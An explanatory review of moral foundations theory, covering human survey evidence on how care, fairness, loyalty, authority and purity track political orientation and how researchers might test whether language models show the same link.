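# Whether language models' moral foundation scores predict their political positions as they do in people

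## What moral foundations are and how they track politics in people

Moral foundations theory, a theory in social psychology, holds that people judge right and wrong by several distinct kinds of concern, such as concern for suffering or for loyalty to a group, and that cultures and individuals give those concerns different weights. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 to describe differences between cultures, but it became much better known for its claim that liberals and conservatives weight the concerns differently and in a predictable way. Psychologists measure the weights with a survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). In recent years researchers have also given the survey to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the scores with the models' political answers.

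### Five concerns in two groups

Haidt and Joseph went through lists of virtues from many cultures and looked for concerns that were widespread and for which evolutionary researchers already had a plausible explanation. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, describe the five that came out of the search. Care covers the protection of vulnerable people and the aversion to seeing others suffer. Fairness covers justice, rights and returning what one has received. Loyalty covers patriotism and sacrifice for one's group, along with a sharp eye for traitors. Authority covers the obedience and respect that subordinates owe, and also the leadership and protection that superiors owe in return. Purity covers chastity, piety and self-control, and the disgust people feel at acts they find degrading. (Much of the literature uses harm,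 reciprocity, ingroup, respect and sanctity as names for the same five.)

The five foundations are grouped by how they help a society keep selfishness in check, which Haidt sees as the function of a moral system. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals and teach respect for their rights. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations because they tie people into groups, roles and duties.

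*When morality opposes justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) argues that, as a first approximation, liberals value virtues based on care and fairness, while conservatives value virtues based on all five foundations. Fairness would then make up half of a liberal's morality and a fifth of a conservative's. This predicts that liberals will score much higher on care and fairness than on the other three foundations, while conservatives will score fairly evenly across all five. Summaries often leave out that conservatives, on this account, also value care and fairness.

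The split between individualizing and binding foundations doesn't match left and right everywhere, as Graham and colleagues point out. Communist movements have put the group far above the individual, and libertarians on the right prize individual liberty. Their prediction was about the present-day left and right, especially in the United States.

According to the theory, the foundations are also an evolved "first draft" of the moral mind that upbringing then edits. A language model has no such first draft, but the political claim can still be tested because the test requires only a score for each foundation and a measure of politics.

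### The questionnaire and how to score it

*Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) set out the standard MFQ, which has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, in two halves. In the relevance half, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" (care) and "whether or not someone acted unfairly" (fairness) are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the judgment half, they rate their agreement with moral statements, such as "It can never be right to kill a human being" (care) or "I am proud of my country's history" (loyalty). The answer scales run from 0 (not at all relevant, or strongly disagree) to 5 (extremely relevant, or strongly agree), according to *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing*.

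Most versions of the questionnaire add two items to catch careless respondents. In *Moving Morality Beyond the In-Group*, for example, Stewart and Morris (2021) excluded people who rated being good at math as more than slightly relevant to right and wrong.

Scoring is simple averaging. The six items for a foundation give that foundation's score, the care and fairness scores give an individualizing score, and the other three give a binding score, a procedure that *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* spells out. Subtracting the binding score from the individualizing score leaves a single number, the moral gap:

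moral gap = (care + fairness) / 2 − (loyalty + authority + purity) / 3

A large positive gap indicates the steep liberal profile, and a gap near zero indicates the flat conservative one. Subtracting also cancels out anything that raises both halves equally. For example, some researchers score answers from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, which adds one point to both halves but doesn't change the gap. A respondent who rates everything high, whatever the content, likewise raises both halves.

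The questionnaire has two parts, relevance items and judgment items. Graham and colleagues excluded relevance items with an obvious connection to partisan politics, so that respondents would not answer from their knowledge of what liberals and conservatives are supposed to think. Some judgment items, however, are close to being political positions. One authority item is "Men and women each have different roles to play in society." A fairness item, which appears in *The Moral Foundations of Vaccine Passports*, is that it is morally wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Some of the correlation between judgment scores and politics is therefore probably due to the wording of the items.

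A 2023 revision, the MFQ-2, mainly changes fairness, splitting it into equality and proportionality (roughly, that people should get what they have earned). UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* lists the six scales as care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The 2009 paper had already allowed that conservatives might care more than liberals about some kinds of fairness, and proportionality is the obvious candidate. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that, in a test with 1,410 people in the United States, India and Canada, the new scores correlated strongly with their counterparts on the old questionnaire and better predicted related traits, such as a preference for group hierarchy. Results from the two versions are still not interchangeable, because a moral gap calculated from the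 MFQ-2 depends on whether one counts proportionality with the individualizing foundations. Most of the human evidence on politics uses the older version.

### Four tests of the political claim

The 2009 paper reports four studies, each with a different method, and some support the pattern more strongly than others.

In Graham and colleagues' first study, 1,613 adults who had registered at a research website rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their moral judgments. They had earlier placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative; 902 called themselves liberal and 264 conservative. More conservative respondents gave lower ratings to care and fairness and higher ratings to loyalty, authority and purity. With age, gender, income and education held constant, politics still predicted all five scores, with standardized coefficients between 0.16 and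 0.34 in size. A coefficient of 0.25 means that a shift of one standard deviation in politics goes with a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in the score. The average coefficient for each of the other traits was below 0.10. The pattern held in the American, British and mixed international subsamples. The differences were a matter of degree, since people across the spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant and liberals on average did not dismiss loyalty, authority and purity.

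The second study, with 2,212 American citizens or residents, added judgment items. (Some participants also answered as they thought a typical liberal or a typical conservative would, but the paper reports only the answers people gave for themselves.) The coefficients for conservatism, again with the demographic traits held constant, were:

| Foundation | Relevance items | Judgment items |
|---|---|---|
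| Care | −0.27 | −0.32 |
| Fairness | −0.36 | −0.43 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Purity | 0.38 | 0.57 |

The large jump for loyalty may be partly because Graham and colleagues designed the judgment items to trigger moral intuitions more strongly than abstract ratings do. The political content of some judgment items probably contributed too. One of the four loyalty statements was that the government should improve the well-being of the nation's people even at the expense of people elsewhere, which is a stance on foreign policy as much as a moral intuition.

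In the third study, 8,193 visitors to YourMorals.org, the website that Haidt's group used to collect data, said how much money they would need to do unpleasant things such as kicking a dog in the head, renouncing their citizenship, or slapping their father in the face as part of a comedy act. Conservatives wanted considerably more than liberals to violate the binding foundations. The prediction failed for care and fairness. Once the model included religious attendance, conservatism was associated with slightly *higher* demands on those foundations too, with coefficients of 0.06 and 0.07. The paper's explanation is that conservatives dislike trading away any moral rule for money, which raised their scores on every foundation. That may well be right, but it was proposed after the result was known. The political difference on the individualizing foundations, care and fairness, therefore depends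 more on the method than the difference on the binding foundations does.

The fourth study used sermons instead of questionnaires. The researchers collected 69 from Unitarian churches, a very liberal denomination, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, a conservative one, and counted words associated with each foundation. Four of the five counts came out as expected, but loyalty words were more than twice as common in the liberal sermons. Raters who did not know where a passage came from then read 3,281 uses of the most informative words in context. Unitarian preachers often spoke of groups and individuals to praise independence from the group, and with the ratings applied, all five differences ran in the predicted direction. Cohen's d, the difference between two means in units of the standard deviation, ranged from 0.41 for loyalty to 1.82 for care; researchers usually call 0.8 large.

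None of these samples is nationally representative. The design is also correlational, so it does not show whether moral concerns lead people to a political side or result from joining one.

### What the scores look like

The most convenient human averages come from the 2011 paper by Graham and colleagues. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave the survey to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and reprinted the 2011 relevance scores as a baseline. Those scores come from 21,933 liberals, 3,203 moderates, 4,128 conservatives and 2,999 libertarians. The last row of the table gives the moral gap for each column.

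| | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives | Libertarians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.93 | 3.68 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Fairness | 4.04 | 3.77 | 3.44 | 3.66 |
| Loyalty | 2.06 | 2.56 | 3.03 | 2.16 |
| Authority | 1.88 | 2.37 | 2.81 | 1.71 |
| Purity | 1.44 | 2.09 | 2.88 | 1.31 |
| Moral gap | 2.19 | 1.39 | 0.55 | 1.73 |

Liberals average 3.985 on care and fairness and 1.793 on the binding foundations, a gap of 2.19. Conservatives average 3.46 and 2.907, a gap of 0.55. Moderates fall in between.

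Even conservatives in the table rate care and fairness above the other three foundations, so a positive gap does not mean that a respondent is liberal. Liberals and conservatives differ by 1.64 points in the gap, of which 1.11 come from the binding foundations and only 0.53 from the individualizing ones. Calculated from the means and standard deviations that Park and colleagues report, the difference between the two groups in Cohen's d is about 0.6 for care, 0.85 for fairness, a little over 1 for loyalty and authority, and 1.5 for purity. Purity is therefore the best single foundation for guessing a respondent's politics in this sample.

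The libertarian column shows that a large gap between the individualizing and binding averages does not imply left-wing views on taxes or regulation. Libertarians' individualizing average is 3.46, the same as conservatives', and their binding average is 1.73, slightly below liberals'. Their gap, also 1.73, is closer to the liberal gap than to the conservative one, yet libertarians are commonly on the right in economics.

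### How strong the link is in general

The figures in the table overstate the divide in the general public, because they come from people who had sought out a website about morality and politics. The meta-analysis *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) pooled 89 samples in which people had taken the MFQ and placed themselves politically. These included 33,804 independent participants and another 192,870 from YourMorals.org. The basic differences between liberals and conservatives held up, but the effects in the YourMorals data looked inflated next to those in the independent samples. *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?* (Young, 2021) estimates that they were about double. If the same is true of the averages, the difference of 1.64 in the moral gap would be closer to 0.8 in an ordinary sample.

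*Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026), a newer meta-analysis, estimates how strongly each foundation is linked to political identity. It pooled 46 studies covering 89 countries plus Hong Kong and Taiwan, with 96,851 participants, and found correlations quite similar to those of Kivikangas and colleagues, whose samples were mostly American or international. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a positive one here means that people who score higher on a foundation tend to label themselves more conservative or right-wing.

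| Foundation | Pooled correlation with conservatism | Approximate spread across samples |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | −0.41 to 0.12 |
| Fairness | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.06 |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 0.00 to 0.52 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.63 |
| Purity | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.61 |

The pooled values come from Castilla-Estévez. The right-hand column, calculated from the between-study variances in the same paper, gives the range in which about 95% of the true correlations in comparable samples should lie. This range is wide enough that a human sample in which care has no relation to politics, or a slightly positive one, would not be unusual. A negative correlation for authority or purity would be surprising.

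These correlations are also modest. Authority scores, at 0.39, account for about 15% of the variation in political self-placement, and care scores account for about 2%. Many conservatives score like liberals, and vice versa.

Even so, the pooled correlations may be too high. The analysis includes the YourMorals data, and correlations for the binding foundations were roughly 0.12 to 0.17 larger in samples from that site. Loyalty, authority and purity also correlated more strongly with politics when researchers used the 30-item MFQ than when they used other scales built on the same theory. Castilla-Estévez reads this as a possible problem with the validity of the scales. This seems right, since a real relation between moral concern and politics should not depend so much on the questionnaire.

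The lowest estimate comes from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated published psychology experiments with new participants. It repeated the 2009 relevance ratings with nearly 7,000 people to test whether conservatives gave more weight to the binding concerns. Park and colleagues list the effect as a Cohen's d of 0.29, compared with 0.43 in the original study. (They print the two numbers with opposite signs, presumably because the coding differed.) A d of 0.29 corresponds to a correlation of around 0.14, less than half the pooled values for authority and purity.

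### Where the link weakens

Some of the variation has known causes. Castilla-Estévez found that the pattern is stronger in countries where individualistic and post-materialist values prevail and weaker where tradition and the group matter more, though the effect of culture was significant only for fairness, authority and purity. Samples that lean conservative overall also show smaller correlations.

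Within the United States, the link between moral foundations and politics varies a good deal with race and political interest. Young reports that conservatism had a very weak association with authority and purity among Black Americans in representative samples. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas reports that Black and Hispanic liberals and conservatives who took little interest in politics did not differ at all in their moral foundations. The link also varies with gender. Conservative women cared about harm roughly as much as liberal women did, and conservative men produced the negative correlation between conservatism and care.

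The finding about political interest is perhaps the most relevant to language models. If the link between moral foundations and politics is clearest among people who follow politics closely and talk about it most, the text they write should show that link more clearly than a random sample of the public would. A model trained on that text might then show a stronger link than the average person does. This is a conjecture, and none of the survey studies tested it.

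### From labels to issues and votes

So far, politics has meant the ideological label people give themselves. That label doesn't fully capture their positions on concrete questions, partly because "conservative" covers at least two things. People can be conservative on social questions such as abortion or the role of religion, on economic questions such as taxes and redistribution, or on both. Lönnqvist and Kivikangas (2019), in *Economic Attitudes, Social Attitudes and Their Psychological Underpinnings*, measured both kinds of attitudes in 9,515 candidates in Finnish municipal elections and found a correlation of 0.41, so even politicians' social views could not be predicted well from their economic views.

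In the meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues, the binding foundations correlated significantly more strongly with social conservatism than with economic conservatism, while differences over care and fairness were related more to economics. The labels in the survey question also seem to affect which of these differences appear. Kivikangas explains in the SPSP piece that people outside the United States tend to associate "liberal" and "conservative" with social issues, where the moral differences concern loyalty, authority and purity, and "left" and "right" with economic issues, where they concern harm and cheating. Castilla-Estévez did not find this effect of labels in the larger set of countries, so the claim about labels is less secure than the one about social and economic conservatism.

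People's views on single issues often depend on how they weigh two particular foundations against each other. *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (Ahluwalia-McMeddes, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of this kind. Attitudes to sexual minorities depend on how people weigh purity against care. For social justice protests the two foundations are authority and fairness, and for whistleblowing they are loyalty and fairness. Reluctance to take a Covid-19 vaccine goes with the weight of purity and liberty relative to care. A respondent's overall moral gap would obscure these differences.

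How moral foundations relate to politics also depends on whom people have in mind. Stewart and Morris note that only 17% of MFQ items specify a group, so one respondent may picture compatriots and another humanity at large. They rewrote every item to refer either to the respondent's own group or to an outside group, and in two of their three studies the groups were Britons and immigrants. Liberals endorsed care and fairness more than conservatives did when the target was an outside group, and conservatives endorsed the binding foundations more when the target was their own. People who favoured their own group more on these scales tended to have more negative attitudes towards immigrants and to feel more threatened by them.

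Votes are the hardest test of whether moral foundations predict politics, because people's political self-labels already predict votes well. In *Moral Foundations and Voting Intention in Italy*, Milesi (2017) asked Italian students in 2010 which party they would support. Among the 179 who chose one of the two main parties, the correlation between a right-wing self-label and a right-wing vote was 0.79. The correlations of purity and authority with a right-wing vote were under 0.30, and those of care and fairness were too weak to be significant. With ideology held constant, each additional point on purity still multiplied the odds of choosing the main right-wing party over the main left-wing one by 2.4, though with a wide margin of error (1.1 to 5.3). Each step to the right on the five-point ideology scale multiplied those odds by almost 8.

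In the same data, however, students who scored higher on authority were less likely to choose the Northern League, a right-wing party that wanted to shift fiscal power from the central state to the regions, than to choose the main left-wing party. Milesi had expected something like this, reasoning that respect for authority includes respect for the state. Milesi also reviews American evidence from the 2008 Democratic primaries. Ideological self-placement did not predict whether Democrats preferred Barack Obama or Hillary Clinton, but moral scores did. Those who scored higher on fairness tended to prefer Obama, while those who scored higher on loyalty and authority tended to prefer Clinton. Moral foundation scores therefore provide some political information that ideological self-placement does not, although self-placement provides far more, and the political preference associated with a foundation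 can change with the options available.

### Does the questionnaire measure five things?

Researchers also disagree about whether the MFQ measures five distinct concerns. If it does, answers to the six purity items should correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to, say, the authority items. Graham and colleagues found that a five-factor model fitted their early data better than models with one, two or three factors. But Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, concluded from five studies with 11,496 people that the five-factor model still fits poorly. Their analysis kept care and fairness but divided the binding foundations into five factors: purity, sanctity, loyalty to clan, loyalty to country, and a narrower form of authority concerned with hierarchy. Other researchers have found that two factors are sometimes enough.

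The individual scales are also fairly noisy. Cronbach's alpha measures how well the items of a scale agree with one another, and 0.7 is a common minimum. In a sample of 75 British students, Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues obtained 0.38 for care and 0.55 for fairness. Low values are common with this questionnaire, and its defenders attribute them to the breadth of the items. Whatever the cause, noise weakens correlations, so care's correlation with politics may be small partly because of measurement error.

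The split between individualizing and binding foundations has better support than the five-way division. Zakharin and Bates found support for both groups as higher-level factors, along with a general tendency to agree with any questionnaire item, which the moral gap cancels out. But UK Values reports that MFQ-2 scores form two clusters in the United States and a single network in Morocco. In a population like Morocco's, the gap might not correspond to any real division in people's moral thinking.

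### What would count as human-like in a model

If language models follow the human pattern, more conservative politics should go with higher authority, purity and loyalty scores and lower fairness and care scores, whether the comparison is across models or across different instructions to one model. The binding foundations (authority, purity and loyalty) should predict politics most strongly. A reversed correlation for authority or purity would be a clear departure from the human pattern. A reversed correlation for care would mean little, because human samples occasionally show one too.

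Models would match the human surveys if their political positions had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 with the binding foundations and, in the opposite direction, 0.15 to 0.25 with the individualizing ones. Somewhat smaller correlations would match Many Labs 2. A correlation of 0.9 with the same sign as in people would still be unlike people, who are much less consistent. The average liberal gap should exceed the average conservative gap by 0.8 to 1.6 points on the 0-to-5 scale, and both should be positive. If the political test has separate social and economic scales, binding scores should correlate more strongly with the social one, and a model could combine a liberal-sized gap with right-wing economic positions, as libertarians do.

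A single set of answers from one model cannot show a correlation, because it gives only one moral foundation profile and one political position. At most, we can check whether a person with that profile would be likely to hold that position.

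## Whether values drive politics, and what each explanation predicts for models

Supporters of moral foundations theory usually explain the correlation between moral scores and politics by saying that moral intuitions cause political views. These intuitions are quick reactions of approval or disgust that people have without conscious reasoning. On this account, someone who reacts strongly to disrespect and betrayal will find conservative positions appealing, drift to the right, and only later come up with arguments for those positions.

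The survey correlations can't confirm that people's values drive their politics, since their politics might shape their moral scores instead, or something else, such as a religious upbringing, might shape both.

### Following the same people over time

Panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions at two or more times, can help separate these possibilities. In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017) reasoned that if evolved intuitions drive politics, a person's moral scores should be fairly stable and partly heritable. When the scores do change, the person's politics should change in the matching direction.

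Smith and colleagues tested this on Australian twins, who answered moral and political questions around 2008 and again around 2010. The results gave little support to any of the predictions. Moral scores shifted a lot between the two waves, more than political attitudes did, and the shifts explained little of the change in political attitudes. Comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who are genetically less alike, also gave little sign that the moral scores were heritable.

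Haidt (2016), in *Are moral foundations heritable? Probably*, replied that the study had barely measured moral foundations. The first wave used two items for each foundation and 23 for political ideology, and the questionnaire's developers had dropped three of those ten moral items from their own 30-item version. When Haidt scored the same ten items in an older database of 28,596 people, average reliability fell from 0.74 with the full scales to 0.53, and the average correlation with ideology fell from 0.45 to 0.29. He argued that the study could not fairly compare changes in moral foundations and ideology because it measured moral foundations much more crudely.

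Smith and colleagues had defended the short scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with four-item versions, but those versions included the original two items. Haidt generated four columns of random digits and found that the average of two columns correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four.

This objection is strong, at least on stability. Noise caps the correlation between two measurements at the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Reliability was 0.53 in the first wave and 0.71 for the 20-item questionnaire in the second (the figure from Haidt's database), so even an unchanged moral outlook would show a correlation of only about 0.61 across the two years.

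Noise also biases the comparison of causal directions. In its simplest form, that comparison uses two equations:

later politics = a × earlier politics + b × earlier moral score

later moral score = c × earlier moral score + d × earlier politics

If values drive politics, b, the effect of earlier moral scores on later politics, should be clearly above zero. If politics drives values, d, the effect of earlier politics on later moral scores, should be clearly above zero. Noise in the moral scores pushes b towards zero. It also pushes d up, because earlier politics then stands in for the part of a person's moral outlook that the questionnaire missed. A poor moral measure could therefore make politics look like the cause even if it had no effect on values.

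In *Ideology Justifies Morality*, Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) tried to answer the measurement objection with three panel datasets from two countries. The samples were more than a thousand people from the American National Election Studies, more than 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks (Penn State, *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*). Political ideology predicted later moral scores two or three times better than moral scores predicted later ideology, and political attitudes were again more stable than moral scores. The researchers found no evidence that poor measurement explained the earlier results.

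It is less clear how decisive this is. *Ideology Justifies Morality* reports "consistent evidence" in its abstract that ideology predicts moral intuitions, but Hatemi and colleagues claim only "some evidence" in their own summary that politics is the better predictor. According to the Penn State account, morals did not predict ideology at all, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of two or three to one. The safest reading is that politics was a moderately better predictor. Better moral scales reduce the bias from noise, but some bias remains as long as researchers measure politics more precisely than morals.

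Haidt also objected that ideology is a social identity and "socially sticky", a problem that better scales would not remove. Someone who becomes more compassionate after travelling in a poor country has no particular reason to change party. Values might therefore steer people towards a side when they are young and have little visible effect later. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because results from a panel study of adults could hardly count against it. Haidt did allow that large moral changes might show up in later ideology.

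The defenders have a more direct answer on heritability. Zakharin and Bates (2022), in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, analysed two twin studies with 2,020 people in total and found strong heritability for all five foundations. This undercuts the claim that the heritability prediction failed, one of the three alleged failures, but it doesn't settle whether moral foundations or political identity comes first. Haidt and his critics agree that political identity is partly heritable too, and the same genes could affect both.

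Research on personality has a similar problem. *Reconsidering the link between self-reported personality traits and political preferences* reports five studies, including two survey experiments and panels from three countries. They show that political preferences had a small effect on how people described their own personalities, about as large as the effect of personality on politics. A questionnaire about right and wrong is probably at least as open to political influence as one about personality.

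### Whose authority, and fairness to whom?

Moral scores also depend on which people a question brings to mind, as Stewart and Morris found with Britons and immigrants. One loyalty item asks whether someone showed love for their country. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, point out that liberals might well score higher on loyalty if the item named a labour union instead.

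They tested the general idea by giving each of 542 Americans either the original MFQ or one of three versions with every item rewritten to be about liberals, conservatives or middle-class people. The table gives the change in the moral score for each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point ideology scale.

| Foundation | Original items | About conservatives | About middle-class people | About liberals |
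|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Loyalty | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| Authority | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Purity | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Values between −0.06 and 0.06 in the table are statistically indistinguishable from zero. On items about conservatives, the most conservative respondents scored about 1.9 points higher on authority than the most liberal ones. On items about liberals, the authority difference disappeared and the loyalty difference reversed. Liberals scored slightly higher on care, and the group in the question made no clear difference.

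In a second experiment, 416 people rated how wrong specific acts were, such as a student calling a liberal (or conservative) professor a fool. This time the care ratings did depend on the group named. Liberals and conservatives each condemned harm more than the other side did when the items named their own group. With the original wording, the two sides did not differ.

However, group loyalty explains only part of the difference, because conservatives still scored higher on all three binding foundations when the questions were about middle-class people. Voelkel and Brandt conclude that liberals and conservatives differ in their moral concerns and also favour their own side, which seems right. This means a standard MFQ score mixes a person's values with their feelings about the groups the items call to mind.

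### Quick judgments and stated principles

If people tailor their moral answers to their politics, they might do so less when they have no time to think. Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues therefore asked participants to choose as fast as they could between pairs of items from different foundations, for example whether it is worse to be cruel or promiscuous, over 160 trials. The choices predicted political orientation in their own right. They were also still related to MFQ scores when participants were doing a second task or had drunk alcohol. Political differences in moral scores therefore probably don't come only from careful self-presentation. But years of partisanship could also produce quick moral reactions.

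Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, also asked for comparisons but reached a different conclusion. Nearly 4,000 people in Britain and the United States saw pairs drawn from 74 short descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the worse act in each pair. The left's and the right's rankings of the acts correlated at 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. When another 2,321 Americans compared MFQ items in the same way, the correlation was only 0.37, with a wide margin of error. Liberals and conservatives thus disagreed far more about abstract principles than about particular acts. The descriptions deliberately avoided political subjects, which may have hidden some real disagreement. But the contrast suggests that the MFQ partly measures how each side talks about morality.

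For language models, that possibility matters a great deal, because how people talk is what models learn from.

### Three explanations of a model's politics

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In post-training, developers adjust it using example answers and ratings of its replies. Either stage could produce a link between the model's moral foundation scores and its political positions.

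The value-driven explanation applies the claim about people to models: something inside the model works like a set of moral weights, and the model's political answers depend on them. This could be true of a model without feelings or convictions, because it requires only an internal quantity that affects the model's moral answers and would change its political answers if someone changed it.

According to the learned-association explanation, the model has picked up a pattern in its training text. People who write about purity and respect for authority also tend to write against abortion, so a model that produces one readily produces the other, though neither causes the other. This explanation doesn't depend on whether people's values or their politics came first, because the text would contain the same pairing either way.

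The separate-training explanation emphasizes post-training. A developer might train a model to give balanced answers on abortion and taxes, while its answers about cruelty and unfairness come from pretraining or harmlessness training. The moral and political answers would then have different origins, and any match between them would be a by-product of the developer's goals in each area.

A model could fit all three explanations to some degree. Pretraining could supply the association, for instance, and post-training could override it on a handful of controversial issues. In their pure forms, though, the explanations lead to different expectations:

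| Test | Value-driven | Learned-association | Separate-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answers | Moral profile and issue stances match | They match, perhaps more neatly than in people | They match only where training pushed both the same way |
| Political personas | Both change, and stances follow the change in values | Both change together, towards a stereotype | Both may change if the persona overrides the trained answers |
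| Moral conditioning | Stances that depend on the value change, and others stay put | Stances change as a package | Stances that the developer trained directly barely move |
| Steering | Changing values moves politics, with little effect in reverse | Changing either one moves the other | Moral scores move without politics |

Default answers are the weakest of the four tests, because a liberal moral profile alongside liberal issue stances fits every explanation in the table. A mismatch is more informative. If a model has a large moral gap but gives centrist answers to every political question, that counts against the value-driven explanation, while separate training easily explains it.

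Moral conditioning can reveal more if researchers check which of the model's political answers change. Someone who cares about purity has a reason to reconsider sexual morality, but not corporate tax. If a model told to value purity also moves to the right on tax, it is probably imitating a conservative. This test works only if the instruction contains no political language, which is hard to avoid when describing values such as respect for tradition.

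Drawing on Voelkel and Brandt's experiment, researchers could also tell a model to value authority and then ask it about obedience to liberal authorities and to conservative ones. The model should favour obedience in both cases if it applies the value itself, but mainly to conservative authorities if it imitates people who talk about authority.

Steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers look for a direction in those numbers that separates, for example, text about loyalty from other text, and then push the activations along it. Text about loyalty is often political, so the direction may also represent political content. Pushing the activations by the same amount in a random direction tests whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. Researchers can also push along a political direction to see whether this changes moral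 scores as much as the moral direction changes political positions. If it does, the learned-association explanation looks better.

### Four units of comparison

The human correlations describe differences between persons, so it doesn't follow that one person whose authority score rises will become more conservative.

Grossmann's *How we connect our political beliefs* gives an example from the work of the psychologist Mark Brandt. Americans who support abortion rights also tend to oppose the death penalty, but the two views may be unconnected in any one person's mind, and changing one might not change the other. PsyPost's *Openness does not predict within-person changes in political beliefs* reports a similar pattern in data from more than 17,000 people in New Zealand. Conservatives scored lower than liberals on openness to experience, a personality trait, but changes in a person's openness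 did not predict later changes in their conservatism, and changes in conservatism did not predict later changes in openness.

The missing condition is called ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one individual for a long time gives the same statistics as looking at many individuals at once. Hunter, Fisher and Geier use simulations to show that processes within a person can be independent of differences between people. One-off surveys mix variation within people with variation between them, and researchers cannot observe the two separately, according to *Between-Person Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems*, which draws on Dutch and American panels lasting from six months to ten years.

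With language models, researchers might compare different models, repeated runs of one model, personas, or one model before and after an intervention, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that they run three models 100 times each. Model A averages a moral gap of 1.0 and a conservatism score of 6 out of 10, model B averages 1.5 and 5, and model C averages 2.0 and 4. Within each model, the two scores vary randomly and independently from run to run, with standard deviations of 0.1 for the gap and 0.3 for conservatism. Pooling all 300 runs gives a correlation of about −0.91, but this reflects differences between only three models, and the correlation within each model is zero.

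A comparison across models most resembles a human survey, with each model in the place of a person, but models are less independent than survey respondents. Several models from one developer may share training text and methods, so twenty models can amount to far fewer separate cases. A developer's general approach to sensitive topics could also affect both moral and political answers, which could create a correlation by itself.

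Repeated runs of one model differ only because the model picks words partly at random or because researchers make small changes to the questions. If the moral scores hardly vary, they can't correlate strongly with anything, even if values fully determine the model's politics. A weak correlation across runs is therefore poor evidence against the value-driven explanation. A strong correlation isn't clear evidence for it either, because a model that happens to agree with most statements in a run could score higher on both the binding foundations and agreement with conservative positions.

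Comparing personas shows which values and political views the model associates with each other in people. Even if those associations are perfectly accurate, the model's default politics could have a different source, much as a novelist can write a convincing conservative character without being conservative.

The remaining comparison, of one model before and after an intervention, is the only one in which researchers deliberately change the model's moral answers and check whether its political answers change too. It can show that the intervention affects the political answers, but further evidence is needed to show that the model's default political answers came about in the same way.

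### Which way a persona test runs

Hatemi warned, in the Penn State account, that "something predicting another measure doesn't prove causation." A person's party predicts their views on many issues fairly well, whatever produced those views. A model's moral scores could likewise predict its political answers without affecting them.

Researchers who assign personas avoid part of this problem, since they control the instruction and can see what it changes. But a political persona tests the wrong direction. The researcher tells the model that it is a conservative and then gives it the MFQ. The political label goes in and moral scores come out, which is closer to the order that Hatemi and colleagues propose than to the one in moral foundations theory. If the same persona also answers questions about abortion and taxes, the causal picture is:

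moral scores ← political label → issue stances

The label alone would make moral scores and issue stances correlate across personas, even if changing the model's values had no effect on its political answers. So even a close match with real conservatives' scores can't show that values produced the politics. To support the value-driven explanation, a study has to change the model's values without using the label.

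Moral conditioning gives a model values without a political label, but the model may infer the label anyway. For example, it may treat an instruction to respect authority as a cue to play a conservative, and answer the political questions accordingly. Researchers can check for this by fixing the label and varying only the value, for example by comparing a liberal who cares a great deal about authority with a liberal who cares little about it. If both give the same political answers, the label probably determined the model's answers under moral conditioning.

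## Models' default moral scores beside their political positions

Most current chatbots give left-leaning answers when researchers ask them political questions without assigning a persona or any values. People who give such answers tend to rate care and fairness well above loyalty, authority and purity, and most of these models do too. But most studies measured either morals or politics, and the main study to measure both in the same models found little sign that one predicts the other.

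### Early models looked conservative

The first results instead showed a pattern that goes with conservative views in people. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) tested several openly available BERT-type models, which predate chatbots, and found that they put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity than politically moderate Americans do. Because these models don't hold conversations, the researchers paired each MFQ item with each possible answer and measured the probability the model assigned to the answer following from the item.

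Pellert and colleagues also gave the models a scale of beliefs about gender. The models tended to disagree that nonbinary identities are valid, for example, and to agree that people of the same sex are much alike. The combination of high binding scores and traditional views on a social issue fits the human pattern, though nobody calculated a correlation. Older training text, in which few writers discussed nonbinary identities, could explain the gender answers just as well.

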